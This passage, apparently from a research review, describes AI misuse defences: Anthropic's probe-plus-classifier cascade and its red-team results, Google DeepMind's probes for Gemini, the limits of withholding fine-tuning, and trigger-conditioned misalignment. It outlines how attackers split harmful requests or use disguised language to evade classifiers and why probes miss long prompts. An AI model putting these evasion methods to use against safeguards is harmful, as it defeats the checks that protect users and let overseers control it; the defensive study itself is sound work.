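Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses of this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The replacement therefore evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation.

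The full system, which Anthropic tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a linear probe on the model's internal states. The model has already computed these states, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model reads the text. The final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Combining a probe with a text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. If the probe and classifier each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, and 10% when they miss the same attacks. An attacker who adapts to the system will look for attacks that both miss.

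This probe also has an easier task than those of Kirch and colleagues. It keeps running while the model writes its answer, and its training labels mark harmful content instead of successful jailbreaks. Different jailbreaks can have little in common at the end of the prompt, but the successful ones all lead to a harmful answer.

Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of testing, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts for the earlier design. This is encouraging, but one case is a small number. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12% if discoveries are independent. The two designs also protected different models. The newer design refused 0.05% of queries in real traffic.

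Google DeepMind built a similar combination to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 5 and 990 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.94, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. Their new probes use the highest score, or the highest average over a short window, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the result.

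In their combined system, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When it passed on about 8% of cases, the system made fewer errors than either part alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

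### Withholding fine-tuning and withstanding prompts

Withholding fine-tuning prevents users from producing a harmful fine-tune's behaviour only if that behaviour requires knowledge the model and the user both lack, or computations that no prompt can set up. Users may still be able to prompt for behaviour that the original model already contains. Kirch and colleagues found that the strongest jailbreak for each model had an average compliance rate of 49.4%, compared with 41.0% for their best attack on internal states and 21.0% for plain requests. They limited the internal attacks to strengths that preserved the models' general knowledge, so stronger ones might have done better. Within those limits, a user with no access to the weights or internal states could get as much harmful help as someone who changed the states.

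Withholding fine-tuning access still makes attacks harder, since fine-tuning usually works at least as well as the best known prompts and needs much less searching. It also keeps users from making a permanently compliant copy of the model that needs no jailbreak.

A defence can also withstand many prompts without having removed the dangerous capability. The inoculated models looked almost perfectly safe until they received the right system prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with two other remedies, mixing harmless examples into the training data and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. With the right trigger, the models were as broadly misaligned as those without any remedy, and the triggers were hard to predict.

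Some defences don't remove the capability. A filter leaves the model unchanged, and a safety prompt has no effect when someone runs the model without it. Even after training makes a model refuse every prompt in a test, steering may still produce the behaviour, as it did in the adversarially trained Llama. In a closed model, a hidden capability does no harm as long as no text can elicit it and the weights stay secret. Tests with prompts can't establish that no text will ever elicit it, and anyone who obtains leaked weights can remove the filter and the system prompt and fine-tune the model.
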